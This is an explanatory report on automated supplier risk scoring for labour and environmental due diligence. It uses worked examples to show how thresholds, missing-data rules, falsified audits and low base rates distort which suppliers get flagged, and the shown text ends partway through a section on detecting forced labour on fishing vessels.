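# The risks of acting on automated recommendations in corporate sustainable sourcing

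## What do these systems recommend, and how is a supplier score made?

In sustainable sourcing, a company considers working conditions and environmental damage, as well as price, quality and delivery, when it chooses suppliers and decides how much to buy from each and on what terms. Large companies now use software for part of this work. The software gathers information about suppliers and turns it into a supplier risk score, a number or band (low, medium, high) that estimates how likely or severe labour or environmental harm is at a supplier. It often also recommends an action, such as leaving the supplier alone, sending it a questionnaire or auditing it. Such software is a decision-support system, because a person formally makes the decision.

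Scoring is one part of human rights and environmental due diligence, the continuing process in which a company finds, prevents, reduces and accounts for harm in its operations and supply chain. German law requires larger companies to do due diligence, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidance on how to do it. Practitioners count a supplier's distance from the buyer in tiers. A tier 1 supplier sells directly to the buyer, a tier 2 supplier sells to a tier 1 supplier, and so on.

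### Why buyers score suppliers, and how many do

Large buyers score suppliers mainly because they have too many to audit. Amazon, describing its AI pilots in October 2025, said its network included hundreds of thousands of suppliers. Its *Supply chain* page reports just over 3,000 supplier audits in 2025. At that rate, auditing even 200,000 suppliers once each would take more than sixty years. A manager can also spend up to four hours reading a single audit report. Many of those suppliers presumably sell things that endanger nobody, but the buyer still needs a way to identify them.

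Companies that don't first choose which suppliers to assess tend to send questions to all of them. The OECD's *How are companies implementing due diligence for responsible business conduct* (2026) cites a finding that 63% of companies that assess their suppliers do so without prior screening, whatever the risk. Much of the work falls on suppliers. *Supporting Due Diligence with IT Tools and Software Solutions*, a practical guide to the German law by Streibelt, Heinze and Drewes, describes them filling in one slightly different questionnaire after another. According to the guide, the law requires companies to look hardest where the risk is greatest, not to analyse every direct supplier every year. Software can help with that first sorting.

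The OECD examined the public disclosures of the 10,000 largest listed companies and found that 47% report environmental criteria for selecting suppliers and 48% report human rights criteria. Only 16% report evaluating suppliers for environmental risk, and 18% for human rights risk. These companies tend to be large, and the two groups account for 42% and 47% of total market value, respectively. The figures count companies whether or not they use software.

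Industry figures for software use are higher. BSR's *Supply Chain Risk Management Tools and Platforms* (2025), a review by a sustainability business network, cites a 2024 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 70% of organisations used sustainable supply chain technology, up from 54% two years earlier. In Germany, IntegrityNext and BME's *Zwei Jahre deutsches Lieferkettengesetz* (2025) found that 85% of larger companies use software to meet their duties under the supply chain law. That survey had 166 respondents, and IntegrityNext sells such software.

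Surveys of AI use vary so widely that no single figure deserves much trust. Runyon (2026), in *How AI is being deployed to end forced labor in supply chains*, reports a survey by Syracuse University and Thomson Reuters in which 13 of 73 organisations, or 17.8%, used AI in supply chain operations; the researchers had contacted more than 7,500. Achilles' *AI accelerates in supplier risk management* (2026) draws on a sample of 2,805 organisations. Among those that answered its questions on AI, 37% were at least piloting it in procurement, supplier risk or sustainability work, and 2% had deployed it widely, according to India Seatrade News (2026). Digital Commerce 360's *Procurement teams widely adopt AI but few achieve maturity* (2025) reports a consultancy survey in which every procurement leader used some AI and 6% called their use advanced. That survey probably counted any use of AI, even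 a chatbot that drafts emails. It seems safest to conclude that scoring software is common in large companies, while most of what they call AI is still on trial or limited to a few tasks.

### From supplier list to purchase order

A hypothetical European clothing company needs a factory to sew 50,000 work jackets, and its buyers have a list of forty candidates.

Buyers first use software for risk screening, an initial check of all suppliers, based mostly on country and sector data, to decide which ones to examine. For a product such as IQ Plus, from the ratings company EcoVadis, buyers only have to upload a list of suppliers with each factory's country and industry. EcoVadis does not contact the factories or tell them that it is assessing them (EcoVadis, 2026). Screening before a contract may also use media coverage, sanctions lists and modelled data about a supplier's business, according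 to S&P Global's *Addressing inefficiencies in sustainable supply chain management*. The result is often a heat map, a chart that colours suppliers by risk.

The company then rates the factories that stand out in more detail. It sends them questionnaires, asks for policies and certificates, and may order an audit. German practitioners call the first pass abstract risk analysis and the second concrete risk analysis. Streibelt and colleagues note that many tools now on sale mainly offer a heat map and a way to send questionnaires and follow up on them.

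The buyers may also want to know who supplies the factory, from the weaver and the spinner back to the cotton farm. Mapping platforms try to reconstruct these links. US customs officers use one of them, Altana Atlas, to enforce a ban on goods made with Uyghur forced labour, and another, Supply Trace, has catalogued nearly four million businesses, according to Runyon. The technology trade association techUK (2026) points out that these maps show which companies deal with one another, but not necessarily the route that a given product took. A spinner with a suspect cotton supplier may have used other cotton for the jackets.

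Once the bids are in, software can estimate the emissions behind each one, often from average figures for the type of product, and rank the bids on all criteria together. Gidiagba, Tartibu and Okwu (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning with Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Models for Sustainable Supplier Selection*, built such a ranking system for the pharmaceutical industry. They asked managers at 34 companies to rate the importance of 24 criteria from 0 to 10, and used one algorithm to condense the 24 into eight. A second algorithm, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose results the program combines), gave each of the eight a weight. A formula then ranked the suppliers by how close each came to an imaginary ideal supplier.

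A supplier's score can hold up an order. BSR describes companies that build risk flags into supplier onboarding and the creation of purchase orders, so that a flagged supplier gets extra checks before any money is paid. Monitoring continues for as long as the relationship lasts. Amazon's system scans news, government reports and economic indicators for signs of trouble such as worker complaints or factory shutdowns. Scores can therefore change after the buyer has made a decision. Some companies told Streibelt and colleagues that their scores had changed without notice, for instance because a supplier had uploaded a document.

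The newest products can act as well as advise. *Deploying AI To Shed Light On The Murky Depths* (Drimmer, 2026), a lawyer's overview of the field, lists AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks a person would otherwise do. BCG's *From AI assistance to agentic orchestration with applied AI procurement* describes leading companies using agents across sourcing, negotiation and supplier management while people steer and challenge them. In the jacket example, an agent might send the questionnaire, read the reply and move the factory up or down the list before a buyer opened the file.

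### The actions a score can trigger

A score can lead a buyer to approve a supplier, question it, audit it, require it to fix a problem, order less from it, or drop it. Some mistakes do much more harm than others. An unnecessary questionnaire wastes a few hours of a factory manager's time, while dropping a supplier needlessly can take away the customer on which the factory's wages depend. A wrong approval may be the hardest mistake to discover, because the buyer stops looking for problems once it has approved a supplier.

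Vendors themselves tend to recommend mild action. EcoVadis, for example, sorts suppliers into six levels. At level 1, the buyer need do nothing further for now. At level 2, a fuller rating is advisable but not urgent. From level 3 up, EcoVadis recommends engaging with the supplier with increasing urgency, but even at level 6, where it calls engagement "essential", it doesn't advise leaving the supplier. The form of engagement it names from level 3 up is its own, more detailed Sustainability Rating, so the screening product also brings in customers for that rating.

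Buyers can attach harsher consequences to a score. In 2018, according to an entry on WikiRate, a database of company disclosures, the materials company Umicore sorted its important suppliers into four bands, from low to high. The band determined whether a supplier then faced a questionnaire, an outside audit or both. The band alone did not end a relationship, but Umicore would end it if either check turned up evidence for a red flag.

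Under the OECD's standards, leaving a supplier may be appropriate if attempts to reduce the harm have failed or are not feasible, or if the harm is very severe. Staying is often preferable if there is a realistic prospect of improvement. Of the 10,000 companies, 24% say they are willing to end a relationship over environmental criteria and 22% over human rights criteria, while 25% report training or working with suppliers to improve their performance.

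### What goes into a score

Screening relies mostly on country and sector indices. For example, Wageningen Economic Research's *Sustainability Insights Risk Assessment Summary Methodology* scores the risk of child labour in Colombia. It starts from national statistics, such as the share of children in employment and the share out of primary school, and puts each on a common scale from 0 (no risk) to 5 (very high risk). It then adjusts the national score for the region and the sector.

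Commercial products do this on a large scale. *Driving better ESG risk assessment with Radar's 340,000 data points* reports that Sedex, an ethical trade platform, covers 248 countries and territories, 99 industries and 14 issues, which gives about 340,000 scores. Each score is for one combination of country, industry and issue, such as forced labour in garment making in one country. Every garment factory in that country therefore starts with the same forced labour score.

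Questionnaires add information from the supplier itself. The electronics industry's Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) weighs a factory's answers about its own practices against the outside risk of its country and product, and expects stronger practices where that risk is higher, according to RBA's *How is the Risk SAQ Scored*. Streibelt and colleagues report a warning from Germany's enforcement agency, BAFA, that nobody independently verifies such self-disclosures.

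It is easier to check that a policy or certificate exists than that it has any effect. EcoVadis's Doc Scan program searches suppliers' websites for documents such as a code of conduct or an environmental management certificate, and scores the documents by type, date and range of topics. It accepts certificates up to four years old and policies up to eight. A good result can lower a supplier's overall risk by two of the six levels, but a poor one can never raise it. A factory can therefore move from medium-high to low risk by publishing the right documents, without an inspector ever visiting.

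Audits come closest to direct observation, though suppliers usually know the date in advance. News provides faster updates. The Smart Cube, a vendor, uses one set of models to filter out irrelevant stories and another to classify and score the remaining events. Shipment and transaction records feed the traceability maps. Many products also use the buyer's own figures on how much it spends with a supplier and how much it depends on that supplier. These figures can change a factory's score even though they are unrelated to harm there.

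Any of these inputs may be missing for a given supplier, and the system must then either leave a gap or fill it.

### Three ways to combine the inputs

The simplest method is a weighted index. People choose the inputs, put each on a common scale, here 0 (no risk) to 1 (highest risk), and decide how much each one counts. The score is the sum of every value multiplied by its weight:

R = Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the value of input i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose that one of the forty jacket factories is in a fairly risky country and a fairly risky sector. It has returned a reassuring questionnaire, and the press has hardly mentioned it.

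| Input | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Sector | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Questionnaire | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Media | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| **Score R** | 1.0 | | **0.41** |

If "high" starts at 0.50, this factory is not rated high risk. It would have scored 0.66 on country and sector alone, with the same relative weights. The entire reduction comes from the factory's own answers and a lack of press reports, neither of which shows that anyone has inspected the factory.

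IQ Plus, from EcoVadis, is a real index of this type. It gives sustainability risk a weight of 70% and procurement risk, meaning the buyer's spending and dependence, 30%. Within sustainability risk, industry and country count equally, so each makes up 35% of the total before any adjustment for documents. Because procurement risk depends on the buyer, two buyers can see different levels for the same factory. If a buyer supplies no spending data, industry and country get all the weight. An advantage of an index is that anyone with the weights can redo the sum. However, EcoVadis says that IQ Plus is not designed to distinguish the actual performance of companies in the same industry and region, so a careful factory and an abusive one get the same level there if their orders are equal and neither has documents online.

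A model trained on past violations can, in principle, separate them. Its developers assemble thousands of past cases, each with what the company knew about the supplier and what auditors found there. An algorithm, rather than the developers, then adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit the findings as well as possible. Meiyappan, John and colleagues describe one such model, PRISM AI, in *Interpretable AI for Risk-Based Assessment in Global Supply Chains*. Amazon trained it on tens of thousands of audit and assessment records, together with questionnaires, incident reports, media signals and country and sector indicators. The system lists the factors that most influenced each prediction, such as a gap in certification. The developers imposed monotonic constraints, which keep the score from falling when a risk factor gets worse.

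Such a model can detect combinations of factors that no committee would think to weight, but it can only reproduce what the auditors recorded. If they missed a problem, the site appears harmless in the training data. This is a particular worry with forced labour. Runyon recalls that ELEVATE, one of the largest audit firms, acknowledged in 2019 that its method was not designed to capture forced labour.

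A language model, the type of program behind chatbots, reads documents and writes an assessment by following instructions in ordinary language, and does not need a table of weights. Amazon has built a tool of this kind that reads audit reports, compares the findings with the company's supplier standards, rates how serious they are and suggests next steps. An early version cut processing time by 65%, and the company's experts review every recommendation.

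Most products combine more than one method. EcoVadis uses machine learning to find and classify documents and fixed rules to compute the level. The Smart Cube uses deep learning to score news events and a weighted average to combine the results. *A systematic review of machine learning applications in sustainable supplier selection* (2025), which analysed 50 papers, divides supplier selection into defining criteria, weighting them, evaluating suppliers and ranking them. Machine learning can be used at any of these stages, so when a vendor describes a score as AI-based, it is useful to ask which step uses AI.

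### The threshold, and the two ways of being wrong

Whatever the scoring method, someone has to set the threshold at which a score triggers an action. With the audit threshold at 0.50, the jacket factory passes with a score of 0.41, and the buyers may approve it without an audit. If its questionnaire had scored 0.5 instead of 0.2, its total would have been exactly 0.50 and it would have been audited. The inputs are so rough that a factory at 0.49 is practically the same as one at 0.50, but only the first can get an order without an audit.

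A supplier is flagged when its score falls on the high-risk side of the cutoff. A false alarm is a flagged supplier where the harm is absent, and a false clearance is a supplier rated low risk where the harm is present.

The base rate is the share of all suppliers at which a given harm is present. Recall is the share of those suppliers that the system flags. Specificity is the share of suppliers without the harm that the system leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged suppliers at which the harm is present.

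A system can have high recall but low precision, or the reverse. Amazon reports 90% recall and 62% precision for its audit-trained model, which means that the model misses about one in ten high-risk sites and that about 38 of every 100 sites it flags are false alarms.

Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the clothing company lowers its threshold from 0.50 to 0.40, it now audits the jacket factory and every other supplier that scored in between. Some of them will turn out to be harmful and some will not. Recall rises or stays the same, specificity falls or stays the same, and the company pays for more audits.

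## What is missing from supplier records, and what do systems put in the gaps?

The jacket factory returned its questionnaire, but buyers often have less information than that. Some suppliers never reply, some send documents that are years out of date, and many firms further up the chain don't appear in the buyer's records. Other entries look complete but are wrong. These may do more damage than blanks, because the software scores them like any other entry and nobody has a reason to check them.

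### Suppliers that nobody has listed

Companies generally know their direct (tier 1) suppliers, but many know little about the suppliers beyond them. *Digital supply chain surveillance using artificial intelligence* (2023) cites figures from the accountancy firm EY in which 40% of companies that sourced only in the UK, and almost 20% of those that sourced globally, had no supply chain information beyond their direct suppliers. A clothing company in that position would know the factory that sews its jackets but not the spinning mill or the cotton farm.

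Commercial databases help only in part. *Reconstructing supply networks* (Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues, 2023) counts fewer than 3 million firms in the known datasets of trade between companies, which is less than 1% of the roughly 300 million that exist. Coverage is also very uneven. *Discovering Supply Chain Links with Augmented Intelligence* (Gopal and Chang, 2021) describes a Bloomberg dataset in which 63% of American companies had a single reported link, while one company had 1,077 known customers.

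Even in a closely watched industry, two sources can produce very different maps of supply links. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026) compares links collected from semiconductor companies' websites with those in S&P Capital IQ, a widely used commercial database. The paper reports that about 78% of the website links were absent from the database, but its raw counts, 380 shared links out of 3,407 from the websites, suggest a figure nearer 89%. Nearly all of the database's own 48,671 links were absent from the web-based map.

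No tool can flag a supplier that isn't in its data. A tool that covers only tier 1 can report no problems in a supply chain that has forced labour at tier 3. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Growing concerns over pitfalls of digital & AI tool use* lists a related concern among critics that such tools encourage box-ticking at tier 1 and draw attention away from the most serious risks in the chain.

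### What suppliers report about themselves

Much of a buyer's information about its known suppliers comes from the suppliers themselves. *Sustainability Software for HRDD* (2026), a critical review by the human rights organisation NomoGaia, compares nine leading platforms used for human rights due diligence (HRDD). In its table, only Sedex draws on fieldwork, and only where someone has carried out an audit. The other eight use policies, certificates, supplier declarations, media monitoring and similar material.

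The review is useful but has clear limits. It draws on the experience of the practitioners who wrote it, not on a controlled test of scores against conditions at a sample of suppliers, so it can't show how often the errors it describes occur. It also asserts that, without verification, there is "no correlation" between the evidence that platforms use and the outcome for the people affected, but it did not measure any correlation. Human rights specialists wrote the review, and it recommends spending on such specialists instead of extra software modules. None of the platforms commented on its description in the table. One asked about the nature of the research, and another arranged a sales meeting and then cancelled it.

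According to NomoGaia, some supplier questionnaires have only five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the supplier breaks child labour laws. A factory that breaks these laws is unlikely to admit it. An honest supplier can also give a wrong answer, because it is rarely clear who in the company should fill in the form, and an employee with no human rights training may assume there are no risks without checking.

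EcoVadis describes more checking than this for its full ratings. It says its AI reads the supplier's existing documents and suggests answers, the supplier approves each one, and analysts verify the rating. Analysts can catch an answer that the documents don't support, but they will have more trouble detecting that a factory ignores a well-written policy.

Documents also go out of date. NomoGaia describes a supplier whose only statement against human trafficking is one paragraph from 2012, but which could still get a low risk rating because a scan of its website had found a policy. This would depend on the product, since EcoVadis's Doc Scan, for instance, has an eight-year limit that would exclude a policy that old.

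A system that rewards documents can flag responsible suppliers and miss harmful ones. NomoGaia's examples of false alarms include a small Canadian business with no website, and an American company in Germany that pays its experienced staff well but has never written a "human rights policy" because German law already forbids child and forced labour. A technology company, meanwhile, may have excellent policies while the mines that supply it use child labour. A large Brazilian mining company may publish detailed safeguards while its contractors conceal engineering flaws that could destroy the villages downstream. These are illustrations, not documented ratings, but such errors follow directly from scoring suppliers on their documents.

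### The wrong place, the wrong product and the quiet press

Even a correct address can mislead a screening system. NomoGaia gives the example of a trading company that mines and refines in the Philippines or the Democratic Republic of Congo, but that a buyer records under its Swiss head office. Screening then produces a low country risk, and the buyer may never look further. The same could happen if the jacket factory belonged to a Swiss group and a clerk entered the group's address. If Switzerland's country value were 0.1, replacing the 0.7 used for the factory, the same factory's score would fall from 0.41 to 0.23.

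A national score can also be too high for a particular site. In India, the risk of conflict is much higher in Kashmir than in Shimla, a hill town further south, but a system that scores only whole countries gives both the same score.

Product categories can also be too broad. Silicon can go into hospital-grade rubber or solar panels, and the two supply chains carry very different labour risks. Nickel for steel and nickel for car batteries go through different refining processes, often in different countries. If the software has one code for silicon and one for nickel, it gives both uses of each material the same product risk. Sector labels can have the same problem. NomoGaia reports that platforms treat telecoms companies as free of forced labour and electronic waste risks. This might be reasonable for a company that only runs a network, but AT&T and Verizon also buy, sell and dispose of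 hardware.

Gaps in news coverage are easy to overlook because the software will usually still produce a number. The jacket factory's media value of 0.1 could mean that reporters had investigated it and found little, or that no reporter had ever gone there. *Data Considerations in Graph Representation Learning for Supply Chain Networks* (Aziz, Kosasih and colleagues, 2021) points out that text-mining methods for finding supply relationships assume that companies' purchases appear in articles or on the web. When Bloomberg's analysts searched for public evidence of trading links that a model had predicted, they found it for 39% of the links with American suppliers, 14% of those with Chinese suppliers and 9% of those with Taiwanese suppliers. Gopal and Chang attribute part of the difference to the languages that an analyst can read. The samples were small, with only 11 Taiwanese links.

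### Hoshine

A supplier's score is sometimes wrong even when the relevant information is public. On 24 June 2021, US customs ordered its staff to detain silica-based products from Hoshine Silicon Industry, a company in Xinjiang, and goods made from them, such as polysilicon for solar panels. Customs investigators had identified two of the International Labour Organization's indicators of forced labour in Hoshine's production, "intimidation and threats" and "restriction of movement", according to Human Trafficking Search's *Withhold Release Order on Silica-Based Products Made by Forced Labor in Xinjiang*. The same day, the Commerce Department added a Hoshine company and four other Xinjiang firms to its Entity List, a separate trade blacklist, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Biden Administration Targets Xinjiang-Based Solar Companies Over Labor Allegations*.

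NomoGaia reports that a year after US customs listed Hoshine, one platform still described Hoshine's sustainability performance as "good". The review doesn't name the platform, date the rating or make clear which US measure it means, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. If the claim is right, missing data is a poor explanation, since the US government had announced its measures publicly. The platform may have failed to update its record or to match the name on the government's list with the one in its own files. NomoGaia says the cause is unknown because the scoring is proprietary.

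### Staged and falsified audits

Suppliers have a strong reason to deceive auditors, so site visits may not correct as many of these errors as they should. *Hidden Harm* (2021), a report by Transparentem, an organisation that investigates labour abuses, points out that a buyer may increase its oversight or end the relationship if an auditor finds violations. When a buyer ties harsh consequences to a score, the threat meant to improve conditions also gives factories a reason to falsify the evidence.

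Factories can deceive auditors by coaching workers, keeping two sets of books, producing fake records and hiding children who work illegally, according to Human Rights Watch. Consultancies in many countries help factories pass audits. According to AsiaGlobal Online, auditors who suspect deception have limited power to challenge it, and the factory often pays for the audit. FEMNET's *The audit charade* reports that factories may also face eight or nine audits a month, under differing standards.

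Cornell University researchers examined 40,458 factory audits and judged that about 45% were based on unreliable or falsified information, according to their article in The Conversation, *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. Of the 31,652 audits in China and India, more than half were unreliable. The problem is not confined to clothing factories, for which the Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'* gives a figure of 41%.

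These figures don't give a worldwide rate of fraud, because the audits came from one unnamed auditing company between 2011 and 2017, and 78% of them took place in China and India. "Unreliable" also covers more than deliberate falsification. Transparentem found evidence of deception at most of the worksites in its disclosed investigations since 2019, but it looks for hidden abuse, so it probably doesn't choose its sites at random. Vendor data show little sign that the problem has gone away. The audit firm LRQA reported that audit transparency worsened in at least 75 sourcing regions in 2023, according to MHW Magazine's *Labour violations on the rise as audit transparency falls*.

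For a scoring system, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. The unreliable audits in the Cornell study showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. So a system that gives credit for good audits, or a model trained on past audits, will tend to give some credit to factories that deceived their auditors. The researchers also found that one auditing firm had audited the same supplier twice in the same period and reached very different judgments.

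Even amfori, a business association with its own audit scheme, calls audits a "snapshot" of a site and says they are "not a standalone solution" to a company's due diligence.

### Why the blanks are not random

Supplier data are rarely missing purely by chance, or what statisticians call "missing completely at random", because the reasons for a blank often relate to the supplier's size or conduct. If the gaps were random, they would do only modest damage, because the suppliers that answered would resemble those that didn't and their average would be a fair guess for the rest.

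One common reason for gaps in supplier records is that the supplier lacks staff or money. A workshop with twelve employees may have no website, no compliance manager and nobody who can answer forty questions in English. Buyers often look for information on suppliers' websites, so they can miss such a workshop. In a British survey of 62 companies in *Digital supply chain surveillance using artificial intelligence*, 78% of those that actively gathered supply chain intelligence used suppliers' websites, while only 27% used external auditors.

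Suppliers may also leave answers blank to hide abuse. A factory that holds its workers' passports has good reason not to answer a question about passports. But firms also withhold information for ordinary commercial reasons. Aziz and colleagues blame missing supply chain data on secrecy and competition, and a factory might withhold the name of its weaver because it fears that the buyer will go to the weaver directly. A buyer can't tell from a blank alone whether a supplier is small, secretive or abusive.

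### Four ways to fill one blank

Imputation means filling a missing value with an estimate, such as the sector average. Suppose now that the jacket factory never returned its questionnaire. Its country, sector and media values contribute 0.21, 0.12 and 0.02, or 0.35 in all. The questionnaire has a weight of 0.3, so the total score is

R = 0.35 + 0.3q

where q is whatever value the system uses for the missing answers. The clothing company still counts a score of 0.50 or more as high risk.

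| Rule for the missing questionnaire | Calculation | Score | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 0.35 + 0.3 × 0 | 0.35 | No |
| Use a sector average of 0.4 | 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.47 | No |
| Drop it and reweight the other inputs | 0.35 ÷ 0.7 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Assume the worst | 0.35 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.65 | Yes |

Every row describes the same factory, so whether it counts as high risk depends only on the rule for filling in missing data. A software developer may have chosen that rule without ever thinking of it as a sourcing decision.

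Each rule also rewards or punishes suppliers for not answering. The factory scored 0.41 with its reassuring questionnaire, but it would have scored a better 0.35 by not answering if the system counted blanks as zero. With the sector average, a factory gains from silence if its honest answers would have scored above 0.4. Dropping the item has the same effect as assuming that the answers would have matched the weighted average of the other inputs, here 0.5, so it isn't neutral either. Only the worst-case rule removes any reason to stay silent, but it also penalises every small firm that lacked the staff to reply, and it could fill the audit list with such firms.

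Another weakness of the sector average is that the system can calculate it only from the factories that answered. If the worst factories tend not to answer, the average is too low for those that didn't answer. Suppose their missing values would have averaged 0.7. A typical one, with the jacket factory's other values, should then score 0.56 and count as high risk, but the system scores it 0.47 and lets it pass.

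Real products use rules of this kind. IQ Plus, for example, reweights when spending data is missing. Buyers similarly fill gaps in suppliers' emissions data with averages for the type of product.

More elaborate systems predict the missing value from similar suppliers, which works badly when there are few of them. *Digital supply chain surveillance using artificial intelligence* describes a hypothetical company that buys a dataset of sustainability scores to predict its own suppliers' scores. The model flags a long-standing, high-performing supplier with operations in New Zealand. Only 3 of the 1,000 companies in the dataset are from New Zealand, and those three have incomplete or poor scores.

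Showing the buyer the range of possible scores would be safer. Without the questionnaire, the jacket factory's score could be anything from 0.35 to 0.65. The threshold lies inside that range, so the buyer needs the answers before it can classify the factory. If the other inputs had contributed only 0.15, even the worst possible questionnaire would have brought the total to 0.45, below the threshold, and the buyer could have classified the factory without the answers. A system can show this range only if it records which values it filled in.

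### Predicting hidden suppliers

Researchers have also used a method called link prediction to try to fill the biggest gap, the unknown suppliers in the lower tiers. They treat the supply chain as a graph, in which companies are points and trading relationships are the lines between them. They hide some of the known lines, train a model to tell real pairs of trading partners from false ones, and then use it to look for relationships that nobody has recorded.

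Alexandra Brintrup and colleagues at Cambridge began with data on the suppliers of Jaguar, Saab and Volvo. They designed clues by hand that two firms trade, such as how far the products one makes overlap with those the other buys. Edward Kosasih and Brintrup then replaced these clues with a graph neural network in *A machine learning approach for predicting hidden links in supply chain*. For each possible pair of firms, the network represents the two firms and their known trading partners as lists of numbers. It repeatedly combines each firm's numbers with those of its trading partners, then turns the result into a probability that the pair trades. One advantage is that the method doesn't rely on suppliers being willing to answer surveys.

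Researchers usually measure accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Mungo and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.8 for the hand-made clues and about 0.95 for the graph network.

Results are weaker for some of the facts a sustainability team most needs. Aziz and colleagues trained a graph model on 41,826 companies in the car industry. On links it had not seen, the model scored 0.877 for who buys from whom, but only 0.613 for the country where a company is located and 0.430 for which certificates a company holds. The certificate score is worse than guessing, although the model scored 0.825 for certificates on its training data.

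Zheng and Brintrup (2025), in *An Analytics-Driven Approach to Enhancing Supply Chain Visibility with Graph Neural Networks*, did better by training models jointly across countries without exchanging the underlying company data. Joint training among countries with similar patterns produced scores of 0.68 to 0.86 for certificates, compared with 0.79 to 0.92 for supply links. Only ten of the 79 countries in the original dataset had enough data to take part, and predictions were generally less accurate for those with smaller networks, such as Brazil and Taiwan. These results are a reason for caution about projects such as *Advancing sustainable supply chains through knowledge graph completion*, which uses graph networks to infer missing sustainability attributes as well as missing links.

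A model with a high AUC can also produce many wrong links. Zheng and Brintrup trained their models on equal numbers of real and false links, a common practice, but in a real economy almost no pairs of firms trade with each other. If one pair in 1,000 does, a model that identifies 90% of the real links and wrongly accepts 5% of the false ones would produce about 55 false links for every real one.

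The models also may not work well on data unlike the data they were trained on. Mungo and colleagues describe a test in which researchers trained a model on a commercial database, mostly of large firms in rich countries, and used it to predict links in Ecuador's tax records, which include small firms. Accuracy fell substantially. Buyers therefore have the least reason to trust link prediction where records are poor, which is where they would most like to use it.

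The Bloomberg study is a rare check outside the laboratory. Nine analysts looked for evidence of 180 links, sampled from the model's top twenty predictions for each company, and found it for 37, or 21%. That is a good yield for an analyst who wants leads. The other 143 links may still be real, since many relationships never become public. But Gopal and Chang go too far in concluding that the predictions "can be trusted" even where nobody finds primary evidence. Their result supports little more than using a predicted link as a reason to ask questions.

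A wrong link can do harm in several ways. *Digital supply chain surveillance using artificial intelligence* gives another invented case, in which a buyer hears of an earthquake in Tokyo and its mapping software predicts that one of its suppliers is connected to a company there. The buyer panics and calls the supplier, who says there is no connection. The software had wrongly labelled the headquarters of a recently merged company as a production site. The buyer loses some time and its trust in the software. Even a correct prediction can cause trouble. In a further invented case, a buyer uses one to renegotiate its contract, and the direct supplier, which regards the information as confidential, ends the relationship.

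The stakes are higher when the predicted link connects a company to forced labour. Aziz and colleagues expect their method to help businesses that want to cut ties with "nefarious entities". Suppose the software gives an 80% chance that the jacket factory buys yarn from a certain spinner. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the spinner uses cotton from forced labour, and if so, a 50% chance that this cotton is in the company's jackets. The overall chance that the jackets contain it is 20%, but the buyer's dashboard may show only a red line from the factory to the spinner. If the link is false, the factory must prove that it doesn't buy from a firm it may never have heard of.

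## How often is a flagged supplier really a violator?

When a problem is rare, as forced labour is, usually fewer than half of the suppliers flagged as "high risk" are violators, even with good software. Harmless suppliers are so numerous that a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than there are violators to find. When a problem is common, most flagged suppliers may be violators, which is what a buyer who sees "high risk" beside a factory's name will probably assume in either case.

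### Two thousand suppliers

Suppose the clothing company has 2,000 suppliers, and 2% of them use forced labour. Its software has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The software then flags 32 of the 40 suppliers that use forced labour and misses 8. It also wrongly flags 196 of the 1,960 suppliers that don't use forced labour, and leaves the other 1,764 unflagged.

| | Forced labour | No forced labour | Total |
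|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 196 | 228 |
| Cleared | 8 | 1,764 | 1,772 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Precision is 32 ÷ 228, or 14%. For any base rate b, recall r and specificity s, the formula is

precision = br ÷ [br + (1 − b)(1 − s)]

where br is the share of all suppliers that are violators with a flag, and (1 − b)(1 − s) is the share that are harmless with a flag.

These flags are useful for deciding where to send auditors. If the company visited 228 suppliers at random, it would expect to reach four or five violators. By visiting the 228 flagged ones, it would reach 32, about seven times as many. But the flags would be a bad reason to drop suppliers. The company would cut off 196 factories that don't use forced labour to get rid of 32 that do, and 8 violators would remain in its supply chain with a clean rating. About one in 220 of the cleared suppliers is a violator, compared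 with one in 50 of all suppliers.

Precision changes a great deal with the base rate, even if the software stays exactly the same:

| Base rate | Violators flagged | Harmless suppliers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8 | 199 | 4% |
| 2% | 32 | 196 | 14% |
| 10% | 160 | 180 | 47% |
| 30% | 480 | 140 | 77% |

Even if the software caught all 40 violators, precision would rise only to 17%. To make half the flags correct while still catching 32 violators, the software would need a specificity of about 98.4%.

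A model's precision in one use is therefore a poor guide to its precision in another. Amazon's audit-trained model had a recall of 90% and a precision of 62%. If its specificity were also 90%, about 15% of the sites would have been high risk. For a harm present at only 2% of sites, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of just under 16%.

To do this calculation, a buyer needs the base rate, recall and specificity, which are all hard to get for forced labour. Employers hide the abuse, so nobody knows the base rate. Measuring recall requires a list of known violators, and measuring specificity requires a list of suppliers known to be clean. Researchers who study fishing fleets have gone furthest in trying to build such lists.

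### Twenty-one known cases at sea

Many large fishing vessels carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts the ship's identity and position. McDonald, Costello and colleagues (2021), in *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor*, used these signals to look for ships that might be holding crews in forced labour. They read investigative reports and asked specialists at campaign groups which suspicious behaviours would be visible from a distance. These included avoiding ports, staying at sea for a long time and switching off the transponder. They chose 27 measures of a ship's movements and characteristics.

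The researchers covered 16,261 ships between 2012 and 2018: longliners, which trail long lines of baited hooks; squid jiggers, which catch squid on lures at night; and trawlers, which drag nets. They counted each ship once for every year it operated, which gave 66,336 "vessel-years". They found reports of forced labour on 193 ships, but only 58 of those broadcast enough AIS data to follow. The main version of the model had 21 positive vessel-years to learn from.

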